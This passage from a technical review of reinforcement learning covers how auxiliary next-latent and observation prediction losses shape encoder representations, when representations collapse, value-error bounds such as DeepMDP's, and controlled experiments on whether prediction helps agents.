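Even after the agent has found rewards, the prediction loss could pull the encoder away from features that fit the values. Voelcker and colleagues studied this in Tang and colleagues' linear model, with a fixed policy, equally common states and optimal heads. They assumed that the transition matrix T has a full set of real eigenvectors and that the reward is a weighted sum of at most k of them, where k is the number of features.

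Their Proposition 5 states that the joint loss then has a stationary point with zero value error. At this point, the encoder's features span k eigenvectors, including all those that make up the reward. The span is an invariant subspace, so the prediction loss has zero gradient with respect to the encoder. It also contains the reward, so the value estimate is exact and the TD loss has zero gradient too. In the two-sign problem, the features {constant, m} give such a point.

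The proposition doesn't show that training reaches this point or stays there. With the prediction loss alone, training would not stay there, because a small amount of n mixed into m grows. Voelcker and colleagues expect the value loss to change this, but leave the proof for future work.

We can solve the two-sign problem by starting from a pair of eigenvectors and adding a small amount of the other sign. The rates below assume that the features have a mean square of 1 and the reward is m.

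| Starting features | Small addition | Effect of the value loss | Effect of the prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant, n | m, mixed into n | grows at 5.26 | shrinks at 0.27λ |
| constant, m | n, mixed into m | shrinks at 0.90 | grows at 0.18λ |

The value loss strongly affects the pair {constant, n} because the value head puts weight on any trace of m it can use. An encoder that starts with this pair will pick up m unless λ is at least 19. The pair {constant, m} is stable when λ is below about 5. Above that, the encoder picks up the distractor despite the value loss.

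These thresholds depend on the size of the rewards. With a reward of 0.1m, both the value weights and the TD errors are ten times smaller, so the effects of the value loss are 100 times smaller and the representation includes the distractor once λ exceeds 0.05. When all rewards are zero, it includes the distractor at any positive λ. So λ may need retuning whenever the scale of the rewards changes.

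In both rows of the table, the two gradients point in opposite directions. Du and colleagues' rule drops the auxiliary gradient whenever it points against the main one, so the rule would favour m in both rows. It cannot help before the first reward, because there is no useful value gradient to compare with and nothing to stop n from filling the latent.

### Observation prediction can exclude the good solution

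Voelcker and colleagues' Proposition 6 concerns agents that predict the next observation instead of the next latent. It states that no stationary point of the joint loss gives exact values if the reward's eigenvectors lie outside the span of the k leading left singular vectors of T.

A two-state problem shows how this can happen. State 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. The reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, so the value function is (1, 0), and the single feature (1, 0) fits it exactly. The feature's next value is zero from either state, so next-latent prediction is perfect and its loss does not change the feature.

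Observation prediction does not. The next state is always state 2, but a linear decoder can output only zero when the feature is zero, so it makes an error in state 2. The loss therefore pushes the feature away from zero there, and the value estimate for state 2 becomes wrong. (A bias unit in the decoder would solve this small example, but not the general problem.)

The proposition is too broad as stated. Any k left singular vectors are stationary under observation prediction, but the proof assumes that only the leading ones, which minimise the loss, are stationary. The two-sign problem is a counterexample. Its T is symmetric, so the eigenvectors of T are also singular vectors, and the pair {constant, m} is stationary under both losses. The pair stays stable if λ is small. Observation prediction excludes the exact solution only when the features that solution needs do not span a set of singular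 vectors, which requires an asymmetric T.

The two propositions are still a reason to prefer latent prediction as an auxiliary loss, even though observation prediction may produce better features when used alone. Under Voelcker and colleagues' assumptions, latent prediction always preserves an exact solution, while observation prediction sometimes removes it.

### How prediction extends the distinctions

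Exact prediction can also make the encoder keep more distinctions than predicting the current values or rewards requires. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* for a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of network that learns by predicting latents. One head predicts the next latent from the current latent and an action, and another predicts some function p of the current observation, such as the reward. Both losses train the encoder, without a stop-gradient.

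The theorem assumes that the environment is deterministic and that both losses are exactly zero for every observation and action. Two observations can then share a latent only if they have the same p now and after every possible sequence of actions.

Suppose two observations share a latent. The head for p gives the same output for both, and that output is always correct, so both have the same p. For any action, the other head predicts the same next latent for both. Those predictions are also correct, so the two next observations share a latent too. Repeating the argument shows that p remains the same for both as long as the same actions are taken from each. The proof assumes only that both heads are exact, so it also holds for a network trained with a stop-gradient.

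Yu and colleagues tested the idea on images that contain between zero and eight objects. Each action adds or removes one object, and the reward is 1 when there are exactly four. The reward takes only two values, but the theorem requires at least nine different latents. For instance, an image with seven objects and one with eight both have a reward of zero, but after three removals only the image that began with seven earns the reward.

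| Losses that trained the encoder | Resulting latents |
|---|---|
| Next latent and reward | nine clusters, one for each count |
| Next latent only | a single cluster |
| Reward only | three rough groups: 0–2, 3–5 and 6–8 objects |
| Next latent and 256 random functions of the image | separate latents, not organised by count |

When the encoder was trained on the next-latent and reward losses together, a decoder could not recover the objects' shape, colour or position from the latent. It recovered position and part of the shape and colour when the random functions replaced the reward, so the choice of p has a large effect on what the encoder keeps.

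The encoder trained with the reward discarded shape and colour, even though both stayed fixed throughout each episode and so were easy to predict. In Tang and colleagues' linear model, by contrast, features cannot shrink, so persistent functions fill any spare dimensions. Yu and colleagues' network had no rule to prevent shrinking, and they used a 69-layer encoder to encourage the network to merge equivalent images.

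The experiment has some weaknesses. The clusters sometimes spread into large blobs during training, and the plots show them at their most compact, as judged by the true counts. The encoder trained only on reward also needed a much lower learning rate to converge.

The theorem guarantees that the encoder won't merge observations that differ in p now or later, but not that it will merge those that never differ. A finite-data version covers only pairs whose difference appears in the data. If an action would reveal the difference but the agent never tried it from both observations, the encoder may merge them. If p is a reward that has always been zero, no two observations differ in p, so the theorem doesn't prevent any merging.

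### When joint training collapses anyway

The theorem also allows latents that are different but extremely close together, and in a random environment, training without a stop-gradient pushes them closer. Suppose the latent in the two-sign problem is cm, where c sets its size. The prediction loss is 0.64c², while the value head can keep its estimate exact by using a weight of 2.17/c. Shrinking c therefore always lowers the joint loss, so the loss has no minimum. The value loss stops c from reaching zero, but c can still become so small that the value head would need enormous weights.

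An experiment by Hu and Xu suggests that joint training can fail in practice. Their planner, VPFlow, normally learns only from values. They also trained a version with a value loss on the encoder's latents and a next-latent loss, which had a weight of 1 and no stop-gradient. On a robotic task with one cube and image inputs, the success rate fell from 79.2 to 0 per cent and the prediction error dropped almost to zero. Hu and Xu conclude that the encoder collapsed.

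The values in this task range from almost −100 to 0, so a constant latent would leave a large value loss. If the encoder did collapse, training did not find the minimum of the joint loss, and step 3 of the argument failed. Success also fell on another task, from 78.4 to 28 per cent, but there the agent received the state variables directly and had no encoder to collapse, so something else must explain that drop. One possibility is that the comparison version never trained its value heads on predicted latents, which the planner relies on.

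VPFlow avoids the conflict by applying the value loss to the predicted latents themselves. It encodes the present observation, predicts the latents that follow each of the next 16 actions, and trains the value head's output for every one of them towards a known return. Each step before the goal costs 1, so a state d steps before the goal has the return

R = −(1 + γ + … + γ^(d−1)) = −(1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ)

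With a discount of 0.99, the return is −9.6 ten steps before the goal and −63.4 a hundred steps before it. A constant latent cannot fit both returns, so collapse increases the value loss. The predicted latent doesn't have to match the encoder's latent for the real next state, as long as both lead to the same value.

The targets also solve the problem of rare rewards. Any later observation in a recorded trajectory can serve as the goal, so the returns vary even if the agent never completed a task. Unlike TD targets, these targets are fixed numbers. But the method works only when the task is to reach a goal and the number of steps determines the return. It would provide no such targets for a single reward that the agent has yet to find.

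### Successor features need an anchor too

Lengthening the prediction horizon doesn't prevent collapse. When an agent learns features φ and their successor features ψ together, the usual TD loss is

‖φ(s′) + γψ(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a)‖²

Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* that constant features and successor features can make this loss zero. With a discount of 0.9, setting every feature to 1 and every successor feature to 10 gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. In a two-room grid world, they found that the successor features of different states became almost parallel during training and that the agent performed poorly.

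Their solution is to drop this loss and train on rewards and values instead:

L_w = ½(r − sg(φ(s′)) · w)²

L_ψ = ½(r + γ max ψ(s′, a′) · w − ψ(s, a) · w)²

The reward loss L_w trains only the reward weights w. The loss L_ψ trains the successor features ψ and the encoder. It is the ordinary Q-learning loss with the action value written as ψ · w. Constant features cannot satisfy both losses if the rewards vary.

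The equations show that these losses constrain ψ only in the direction of w. This is weaker than the claim by Chua and colleagues that minimising them also minimises the original successor-feature loss. In the two-sign problem with features m and n and reward m, w is (1, 0), so the losses require the first component of ψ to be 2.17m and leave the second unconstrained. As with any value loss, the current reward determines what the agent has to learn.

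In practice, the successor features captured more than this minimum. In a small grid world, a separate decoder could accurately recover the true successor representation from them. Across grid worlds, three-dimensional rooms and simulated robots with changing tasks, the agent learned about as well as, or better than, Double DQN and agents that prevented collapse by reconstructing the input or keeping features orthogonal.

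Removing the stop-gradient from L_w made learning worse in a three-dimensional four-room environment. Chua and colleagues cite earlier work by Ma and colleagues in which training features to predict rare rewards drove the features towards zero. When almost every reward is zero, features close to zero predict it well, so the reward loss can cause the collapse it is meant to prevent.

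## Nonlinear encoders and predictions conditioned on actions

In the linear theory, each feature's prediction error affects the value error in proportion to the weight the value estimate places on that feature. Many agents put several nonlinear layers between the latent and the action values, so they have no such weights. The value error of these agents can still be bounded, using a limit on how steeply values change from one latent to another instead of the weights.

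### An error bound for nonlinear latents

Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, derived the bound for a latent model with two heads. From a latent and an action, one head predicts the reward and the other predicts the probability distribution of the next latent. The model therefore has action values of its own, Q̄. For a policy that chooses actions from the latent,

|Q(s, a) − Q̄(φ(s), a)| ≤ (L_R + γKL_P)/(1 − γ)

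L_R is the largest error in the predicted reward over all states and actions, and L_P is the largest error in the predicted distribution of the next latent. K is the most the model's values change per unit of distance between latents.

Gelada and colleagues measure L_P by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least cost of rearranging one distribution into another when moving probability costs its amount times the distance moved. If the next latent is certain in both, this is just the distance between the predicted latent and the real one. The Wasserstein distance is also the largest difference between the two distributions' averages of any function with a slope of at most 1. A value function with slope K can therefore turn an error of L_P into a value error of at most KL_P. If G is the largest gap between Q and Q̄, then

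G ≤ L_R + γ(KL_P + G)

and solving for G gives the bound. It contains the same two errors as Parr and colleagues' formula, one for the reward and one for the next features. Making every latent ten times smaller divides L_P by ten but multiplies K by ten, so an encoder cannot improve the bound by shrinking its latents, although this does lower its prediction loss.

The bound applies to values computed from the latent model, whereas an agent with an auxiliary loss learns its values directly. A second result therefore compares the true values of two states:

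|Q(s₁, a) − Q(s₂, a)| ≤ K‖φ(s₁) − φ(s₂)‖ + 2(L_R + γKL_P)/(1 − γ)

If both prediction errors are zero, states with the same latent have the same action values, and states with nearby latents have similar ones. A value head can then fit the action values with a smooth function. In the two-sign problem, the latent n predicts its own next distribution without error, but its reward error is 1. The bound therefore allows two states that share a latent to differ in value by up to 20, although the actual difference is 4.35.

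A nonlinear head also avoids a failure of the linear theory. In Song and colleagues' example, the optimal value is |x|/(1 − γ), both DeepMDP errors are zero, and a nonlinear head can represent |x|.

Training minimises a network's average error, and the first bound also holds on average over the states and actions that the policy produces. For two particular states, the averaged version of the second bound divides the error by how often the policy visits each one, so it guarantees little about states the policy rarely visits.

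### The smoothness assumption

These bounds are informative only if K is not too large. Gelada and colleagues assume that taking the same action from two latents multiplies the distance between them by at most some factor K_P, and that K_P is below 1/γ. If the reward head has slope K_R, the values of the model's optimal policy then have a slope of at most

K_R/(1 − γK_P)

In the two-sign problem, the two values of the latent m are 2 apart, and the distributions that follow them are 1.2 apart. This makes K_P 0.6, and K_R is 1, so the limit is 2.17, which equals the slope of V. In Song and colleagues' example, K_P is 1 and the limit is 10 at a discount of 0.9, again the true slope. Other policies can have steeper value functions, for instance if they switch abruptly between actions.

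A thin wall breaks the assumption when the latent is the agent's position. If the agent moves right from two positions one step apart, on either side of the wall, the wall blocks the move from the left-hand position and the distance doubles. K_P is then at least 2, above the limit of 1.11 for a discount of 0.9. Values can also jump at the wall. If the goal is next to it on one side and the way around takes 40 steps, a goal reward of 1 is worth almost 1 on the near side and 0.015 on the far side. An encoder could restore smoothness by placing the two sides far apart in latent space. Gelada and colleagues also penalize the networks' gradients to keep the slopes small.

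The assumption is unnecessary when every episode ends after a limited number of steps. Another option is to measure L_P by total variation, which compares probabilities without regard to distance. The largest absolute value then replaces the slope K, and it is finite whenever rewards are bounded. But total variation treats a deterministic prediction that is slightly off as completely wrong, and the second bound, on states with nearby latents, does not carry over.

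Gelada and colleagues tested the losses on a simulated agent that earns reward for running clockwise around a ring. The encoder mapped images of 32 by 32 pixels to a two-dimensional latent that recovered the agent's position. When they added three identical rings and confined the agent to one at random, the latent contained almost no information about which ring the agent was in. Early in training, the latents tended to be near zero in every state, because this made the transition loss zero. They became informative after a few thousand updates, once the reward loss outweighed the benefit of making transitions easy to predict. Gelada and colleagues report that this collapse is much harder to escape in Atari games and suggest adding a value loss.

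### What the latent has to determine

*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) classifies encoders by what their latents determine. The first column below uses shortened versions of the paper's names.

| Encoder | The latent determines | Enough in the two-sign problem |
|---|---|---|
| Value-preserving | optimal action values | m |
| Self-predictive | expected reward and next-latent distribution for each action | m |
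| Observation-predictive | expected reward and next-observation distribution for each action | m and n |

Every observation-predictive encoder is self-predictive if it can update its latent from the new action and observation. Every self-predictive encoder is value-preserving, because its latents contain everything needed to solve the Bellman equation. Neither converse holds. For example, the latent m is self-predictive but does not determine the next n.

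An encoder can preserve values without being self-predictive. Suppose state A gives a reward of 0.9 now and nothing later, while state B gives nothing now and leads to state C, which gives a reward of 1. With a discount of 0.9, A and B both have a value of 0.9. An encoder can merge them without any value error, but their shared latent determines neither the reward nor the next state.

Adding exact next-latent prediction rules out this merger. A and B would have to lead to the same latent, but A leads to a state worth 0 and B to one worth 1. More generally, Ni and colleagues prove that if a latent determines both the optimal action values and its own next distribution, it also determines the expected reward. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives the reward directly:

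R(z, a) = Q(z, a) − γE[max Q(z′, a′)]

In the two-sign problem this is 2.17m − 0.9 × 0.6 × 2.17m = m. An agent that trains its encoder on a value loss and a next-latent loss therefore doesn't need a separate reward head, at least if both losses reach their ideal solutions.

The approximate version is also fairly tight. If the action values are wrong by at most α and the next-latent distribution by at most δ, the reward error is at most

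(1 + γ)α + γKδ

At a discount of 0.9, the first term is only 1.9α. But the theorem assumes the values are already accurate, and Ni and colleagues don't analyse whether joint training makes them accurate. While the values are still zero everywhere, the formula gives a reward of zero everywhere.

The theorem also requires predicting the whole distribution of the next latent, not just its average, which is what a squared-error loss targets. Suppose a latent x has value |x|, and one action leads to x = 0 while another leads to x = 1 or x = −1 with equal probability. The average next latent is 0 for both actions, but the average next value is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. In deterministic environments, the average determines the whole distribution, so a squared-error loss is enough.

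### Extending the result to histories

When a single observation does not reveal the state, the encoder can take the history of actions and observations as input. The same definitions and implications then apply to histories, and a self-predictive latent is the information state described earlier for POMDPs. The condition on updating the latent becomes important when the encoder uses histories.

The float/reset problem shows that a latent can predict the next observation exactly without being self-predictive. The probability that a reset would produce a 1 is 0.5 after either one float or two. A latent equal to this probability predicts the next observation exactly for both actions. But a second float leaves the probability at 0.5 and a third lowers it to 0.375, so the agent cannot update the latent from its current value.

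(Ni and colleagues also state that exact next-latent prediction guarantees that an agent can update the latent in this way. A counterexample is a series of independent coin flips and a latent that records whether the last two flips match. Its next value is always equally likely to be "match" or "no match", so prediction is exact, but updating it requires knowing the last flip. The implications in the table do not depend on this claim.)

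If next-latent prediction is exact for one step, it is exact for any number of steps, because the agent can apply the same transition probabilities repeatedly. These probabilities and the expected one-step reward together determine the expected reward after any sequence of actions. Lehnert and Littman called this property reward-predictive, and here it applies to histories.

### Why the prediction head needs the action

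In the two-sign problem, every action has the same effect. Suppose instead that the state is a single sign, m, which the action "keep" preserves and the action "flip" reverses. The policy picks between the two actions at random, the reward is m, and the discount is 0.9.

After a random action, the next m is equally likely to be +1 or −1, whatever it is now. Its expected value is zero, so all reward after the present step averages out and V = m. The action values are

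Q(m, keep) = m + 0.9m = 1.9m

Q(m, flip) = m − 0.9m = 0.1m

The better action depends on m, but if a prediction head doesn't receive the action, its best prediction is zero, with a mean squared error of 1. In Tang and colleagues' linear model, the optimal head for the feature m is then F = 0, so the encoder receives no gradient. A head that receives the action predicts m after keep and −m after flip, with no error.

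The averaged prediction is correct for the random policy's state values, but it cannot be used to choose actions because averaging removes the information that distinguishes them.

### State values, action values and advantages

Tang and colleagues' theory averages over the policy's actions, although many practical agents give the action to the prediction head. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, by Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues, extends the theory to separate heads for each action. It compares three objectives:

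1. One head predicts the next latent without knowing the action.
2. A separate head for each action predicts the next latent.
3. The loss is the second objective's loss minus the first's.

As before, the heads are always optimal and the targets have a stop-gradient. The analysis also assumes a uniformly random policy, equally common states, and symmetric transition matrices with the same eigenvectors for every action. Under these assumptions, the first objective ranks eigenvectors by the square of their mean eigenvalue over actions, the second by the mean of their squared eigenvalues, and the third by the variance of their eigenvalues over actions, which is the second quantity minus the first.

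Adding the distractor n to the keep/flip problem shows the effect. The eigenvalue of m is 1 for keep and −1 for flip. If n still keeps its sign with probability 0.95 whatever the agent does, its eigenvalue is 0.9 for both actions.

| Function | Without the action | With the action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| n | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| m | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| mn | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

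An encoder limited to two features keeps the constant and n when it maximises the first objective's score. With action-conditional heads, it keeps the constant and m instead, because the agent's actions affect m. It therefore drops the distractor without using any reward. Conditioning on the action would change nothing if no action affected the sign that determines reward, as in the original two-sign problem. The action-conditional objective would also favour an irrelevant lamp if the agent could switch it on and off.

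Khetarpal and colleagues connect the objectives to values by considering random rewards with no preferred direction. The first objective is then equivalent to fitting a one-step state value, which is the expected reward one step later under the policy. The second fits a one-step action value, which is the expected reward one step after a given action. The third fits a one-step advantage, which is the action value minus the state value. (The full advantage of an action is Q − V, which in this problem is 0.9m for keep and −0.9m for flip.) Each objective also includes a second term that fits the corresponding one-step quantity for the closest reward the features can express.

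The equivalence covers only one step, so a further experiment tested how well the features fit full value functions in 100 random problems, each with ten states, four actions and four features.

| Mean squared error in fitting | Without the action | With the action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| State values | 6.32 | 6.48 | above 10,000 |
| Action values | 8.31 | 8.01 | above 10,000 |
| Advantages | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.43 |

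The advantage results agree with the theory. The small gain in fitting action values is within the margin of error, so it is weak evidence that conditioning on the action improves Q directly. The third objective always drops the constant function, which has eigenvalue 1 for every action. Discounting enlarges the constant part of a value function more than any other part, so this objective fails on both kinds of value.

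Another advantage of conditioning on the action is that the transition probabilities for a given action stay the same when a learning agent's policy changes. When Khetarpal and colleagues perturbed the policy, the action-conditional features changed least of the three feature sets in 76 to 91 per cent of runs, depending on the starting policy.

The losses were also added to deep agents, with ten runs per setting. In four small grid-world tasks, the action-conditional loss did better than the averaged one in three and similarly in the fourth, while the third objective did badly in all four. With DQN, the action-conditional loss did better than the averaged loss in two of three classic control tasks and similarly in the other.

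### Learned state-action features in MR.Q

Another way to include the action is to encode it together with the state. In the keep/flip problem, let a be +1 for keep and −1 for flip. The next sign is then am. No linear head can compute this product from m and a, but an encoder can provide it as a feature. With the features m and am,

Q = m + 0.9am

so the action value is linear in the features. The pair also spans an invariant subspace under the random policy, because the expected next value of m is am and that of am is zero.

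MR.Q, the agent that Fujimoto and colleagues developed, learns features of this kind. One network, f, encodes the state as z_s, and another, g, combines z_s with the action to produce z_sa. The starting point is Parr and colleagues' equivalence applied to state-action pairs. Fujimoto and colleagues turn it into a training loss for the features themselves:

(z_sa · w_r − r)² + λ‖Wz_sa − z_s′a′‖²

Here w_r and W are linear heads that predict the reward and the next features. If both errors are zero in expectation, the true action values are linear in z_sa.

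Fujimoto and colleagues identify two problems with this loss. Its target depends on the next action, and therefore on the policy, and the features can collapse, especially when rewards are rare or the data cover only some states and actions. MR.Q therefore predicts the next state's latent, z_s′, and computes that target with a periodically updated copy of f.

These changes remove the guarantee of linearity, so MR.Q uses a nonlinear value head. A further theorem shows that a suitable function from z_sa to the action values exists if z_sa determines the expected reward and the distribution of the next latent. Ni and colleagues' self-predictive encoder meets the same condition. Like any squared-error loss, MR.Q's loss does not guarantee this condition in stochastic environments.

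The full encoder loss covers a short sequence of H steps. Starting from z̃₀ = f(s₀), the model repeatedly feeds its own predicted latent back in:

(z̃ₜ, r̃ₜ, d̃ₜ) = M g(z̃ₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

where M is a linear head and d is a signal that marks whether the episode has ended. The loss is the sum over t = 1, …, H of

λ_R CE(r̃ₜ, two-hot(rₜ)) + λ_D‖z̃ₜ − z̄ₜ‖² + λ_T(d̃ₜ − dₜ)²

The slower copy of f produces the latent target z̄ₜ. For the reward, the head outputs a score for each fixed reward level. The two-hot target divides its weight between the two levels nearest the real reward. CE is the cross-entropy, a standard loss for comparing distributions. The levels are further apart for large rewards, so the same settings work across a wide range of reward sizes. The weight λ_T stays at zero until the agent first sees an episode end.

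Ni and colleagues' argument for omitting the reward head assumes that the latent preserves values. It does not apply to MR.Q, because the value loss does not train MR.Q's encoder. In MR.Q, the reward head is the main source of information about which features matter. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the predictions as dense auxiliary supervision and notes that the agent neither plans nor trains on imagined trajectories.

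Fujimoto and colleagues also reversed the changes they had made to the linear theory. The table shows how this affected performance, averaged over five runs, on control tasks with state variables as input and on Atari games.

| Change to MR.Q | Control (return out of 1,000) | Atari (human-normalised score) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear value head | −580 | −1.35 |
| Next state-action features as the target | −150 | −0.38 |
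| The same target, but from the current encoder and with its gradient | −350 | −0.86 |
| All of the above | −720 | −1.69 |
| Nonlinear prediction head | 0 | −0.07 |

The version closest to the theory performed worst, so the linear equivalence alone cannot explain why MR.Q works. The results do support keeping the prediction head simple, since replacing the linear head with a more powerful one did not improve performance. However, a simple head needs a latent representation that makes prediction easy.

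### The case for predicting only values

Researchers who favour value equivalence object that matching the whole next latent is more than an agent needs. Farahmand and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a model should learn to predict the expected value of the next state, and Grimm and colleagues developed the idea in 2020. In their definition, a model is value-equivalent to the environment for a chosen set of policies and value functions if both give the same result for

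E[r + γV(s′)]

for every policy and value function in the set. The model can be wrong about everything else.

With the latent (m, n) and reward m in the two-sign problem, the value estimate puts a weight of 2.17 on m and none on n. A model that always predicts zero for the next n therefore gives the same values as a perfect one. A next-latent loss still penalises its errors in n, and a small network may waste capacity on reducing them. The DeepMDP bound also demands accuracy that the values don't need, because the Wasserstein distance covers every function with a limited slope, including those that no reward in the problem would produce. Ni and colleagues classify MuZero, a planning agent, as training its latents for rewards and values with no next-latent loss, and its results show that this approach can work at scale.

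The first reply is that the objection applies more strongly to predicting observations than to predicting latents, because a latent, unlike an observation, can leave out n. The objection still applies to latents to some extent, because persistent distractors may fill any spare dimensions.

A stronger reply is that the agent doesn't know in advance which value functions it will need. Merging states A and B is harmless until the reward in C changes. Before the first reward, even a model with a constant latent is value-equivalent for the values seen so far. Enlarging the set of policies and value functions solves this, but it also removes the benefit of a simpler model. Grimm and colleagues showed that fewer models are value-equivalent as the set grows, until only the true model of the environment remains.

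In Atari experiments, Gelada and colleagues compared auxiliary losses by adding them to C51, an agent that learns a probability distribution over returns. Predicting the next latent and the reward improved C51's scores on nearly all of 60 games, with three runs per game. When they replaced next-latent prediction with a loss that only required the value head to give the right output on the predicted latent, the agent tended to do worse than C51 alone. Reconstructing the present observation and predicting the next one also gave worse results than next-latent prediction.

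This is evidence against one value-based auxiliary loss in one type of agent. A value loss already trained the agent's encoder, so a second one may have added little new information. Value-based prediction can help more when the agent plans, as in Hu and Xu's VPFlow, where adding a next-latent loss lowered success.

### When accurate one-step prediction is not enough

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, argue that a latent can predict accurately one step ahead and still mislead a planner. They start from LeWorldModel, which predicts the results of many action sequences and chooses the one whose final latent is closest to the goal's latent. Distance between latents therefore replaces a value function. In the thin-wall example, the agent's position predicts its next position perfectly, but a planner that uses distance would treat a position just across the wall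 from the goal as almost at the goal.

Their method, RC-aux, makes three changes. It trains the model on several steps at a time, with each predicted latent as the input for the next step. It also trains a head to estimate whether the agent can get from one latent to another within h steps. If two latents are Δ steps apart in a recording, the label is 1 when h is at least Δ and 0 otherwise. The same pair can have either label, depending on h, so detecting that both latents come from the same recording isn't enough to predict the label. Some labels are wrong, because a shorter path may exist that the recording does not show. Finally, the planner can reduce the cost of sequences that pass through latents from which the goal appears reachable in the remaining steps.

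On a navigation task with a wall, RC-aux had a success rate of 83.6 per cent, compared with 52.8 per cent for LeWorldModel. RC-aux also improved on LeWorldModel with additional training in three other tasks, but not in a fifth, where all versions had high success rates. The large gain on the wall task fits the explanation that distance was misleading, but these comparisons do not separate the effects of the three changes.

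The result is consistent with Ni and colleagues' theorem that a model that predicts one step exactly also predicts every longer horizon exactly, because learned predictions have small errors. If each step adds an error of ε and multiplies earlier errors by K_P, the error after ten steps can reach 10ε when K_P is 1 and 1,023ε when it is 2. Training on several steps at a time penalises this growth directly.

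An agent that uses next-latent prediction only as an auxiliary loss is less affected by both problems. It does not feed predictions back into the model when choosing actions, so their errors do not build up in this way. Its value head can also learn that two nearby latents on opposite sides of a wall have very different values. But the head then has to fit a steep function, and at a discount of 0.9 the DeepMDP bound allows a value error up to 9K times the error in the predicted latent.

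## Controlled experiments on whether prediction helps

Only experiments can show how much a prediction loss helps an agent with a nonlinear network and a changing policy. Ideally, researchers would compare agents that differ only in the auxiliary loss. In practice, they often also add an output head, a loss weight and a safeguard against representation collapse, any of which can change performance. Some researchers test whether prediction speeds up learning of the agent's current task, while others freeze the encoder and test how well it supports a new task.

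### Learning the current task

Fang and Stachenfeld (2023), in *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain*, trained a Double DQN agent to find a reward in an 8-by-8 grid from images that showed the agent's position but not the reward. One part of the auxiliary loss trained a head to predict the next latent, and the other pushed the latents of randomly chosen states apart to prevent collapse. The researchers compared agents trained with both parts, with only the separating part, and with no auxiliary loss. The agent with only the separating part is a useful control because it shows what preventing collapse achieves without prediction.

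All three agents learned the task with a ten-dimensional latent, but the one that made predictions needed the fewest training steps on average over 45 runs. It could also learn with a smaller latent than the others needed, including the agent that used the separating loss without prediction.

Fang and Stachenfeld also measured collapse directly and found that, without an auxiliary loss, more of the latent's units stayed at zero throughout the task and the latents of random pairs of states remained more alike. Both auxiliary losses moved the latents apart, but only the one with prediction helped when the latent was small, so preventing collapse can't be the whole explanation for why prediction helps. In plots of the latents, prediction reproduced the layout of the grid, while the separating loss spaced the states evenly whether or not they were neighbours.

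The researchers tuned the loss weights separately for each agent, which weakens the control. The separating loss had a weight of 0.0001 in the agent without prediction and 0.00001 in the agent with it, so the two agents differ in more than prediction.

The benefit disappeared as the environment more often replaced the agent's chosen action with a different one. Fang and Stachenfeld normally collected training data with a random policy. Under such a policy, these replacements leave the average transition probabilities between states unchanged and only make the effect of a given action harder to predict. This suggests that the benefit came from predicting what each action does, although the replacements also change the values the agent has to learn.

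*PAVE* (2026) makes a stricter comparison in robot manipulation. Its value network also predicts the latents that follow a sequence of actions, and two versions differ only in the weight of this prediction loss, which is zero in one of them. Adding the loss raised the success rate from 85.5 to 87.0 per cent on one benchmark and from 44.3 to 45.2 per cent on another. Gains this small could reflect variation between training runs. The network also started from pretrained visual features, which may have left little for prediction to add. It estimates state values, so the result is not direct evidence about action values.

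The amount of data per update may also affect how much prediction helps. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) introduces an agent that learns action values only from data its current policy has just collected. Its auxiliary task made the most difference when each update used fewer samples, which fits the original motivation for auxiliary losses.

### Prediction with and without the value loss

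Voelcker and colleagues tested their linear analysis on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games on a 10-by-10 grid. They trained Double DQN agents to predict either latents or observations, with 30 runs per setting. They compared joint training with a stand-alone setting, in which the prediction loss alone trained the encoder, and the value head used the resulting features.

| Setting | Expected result | Result in the five games |
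|---|---|---|
| Joint training | Latent prediction beats observation prediction | It did in three games, and neither loss did worse than plain DQN |
| Prediction alone | Observation prediction is better | Clearly better; latent prediction learned nothing useful in several games |
| Scrambled observations | Latent prediction suffers less | All agents suffered badly, but latent prediction recovered more in *Seaquest* and *Freeway* |
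| Random noise added | Little harm to any agent | Latent prediction had a small advantage in some games |
| Two extra copies of *Freeway* added | Latent prediction copes best | No clear advantage for any loss, and in several cases no learning at all |

The first two results support the theory, since the ranking of the two losses changed when the value loss stopped training the encoder. The exception was *Seaquest*, where observation prediction did much better alone than with the value loss and matched latent prediction trained jointly. *Seaquest* has the rarest rewards of the five games, so the value gradient may have harmed the features, as Lyle and colleagues found in other games with rare rewards.

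Voelcker and colleagues reported game scores but did not examine the latents. Where latent prediction alone failed, the latents may therefore have collapsed, or they may have held varied features unrelated to the reward, like the pair {constant, n} in the two-sign problem.

The researchers scrambled the observations by multiplying each one by a random invertible matrix of zeros and ones. In the linear model, this should not change the solution that latent prediction converges to. But the encoder begins with a convolutional layer, which works best when neighbouring pixels are related. Scrambling destroys that relationship, so it also made the network less suited to its input. Performance fell most for plain DQN, which has no prediction loss, so the prediction losses were not the main cause of the drop.

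Of the two distractors, the random noise was unpredictable because it was independent at each step. The extra *Freeway* games, in which a program pressed random buttons, contained traffic that moved in a regular way. In the linear theory, a latent can either leave out this traffic or use up its capacity representing it. Voelcker and colleagues had expected latent prediction to be especially useful with distractors, but the MinAtar results do not support this. They note that an earlier study by Tomar and colleagues, which used more complex images, found only limited benefit from latent prediction.

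Latent prediction did much better on 15 simulated control tasks, with 10 runs each, than in MinAtar, especially when it alone trained the encoder. When a simulated humanoid was added as a structured distractor, agents learned a useful policy in only seven of the tasks. Latent prediction did better in three of these and worse in one. Voelcker and colleagues suspect that frequent rewards explain much of the difference from MinAtar. But when prediction alone trained the encoder, rewards could affect the encoder only through the data that the policy collected. The form of the observations may matter more, since these agents received a list of state variables instead of an image. The researchers also warn that 10 runs may be too few.

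### Whether the value loss alone prevents collapse

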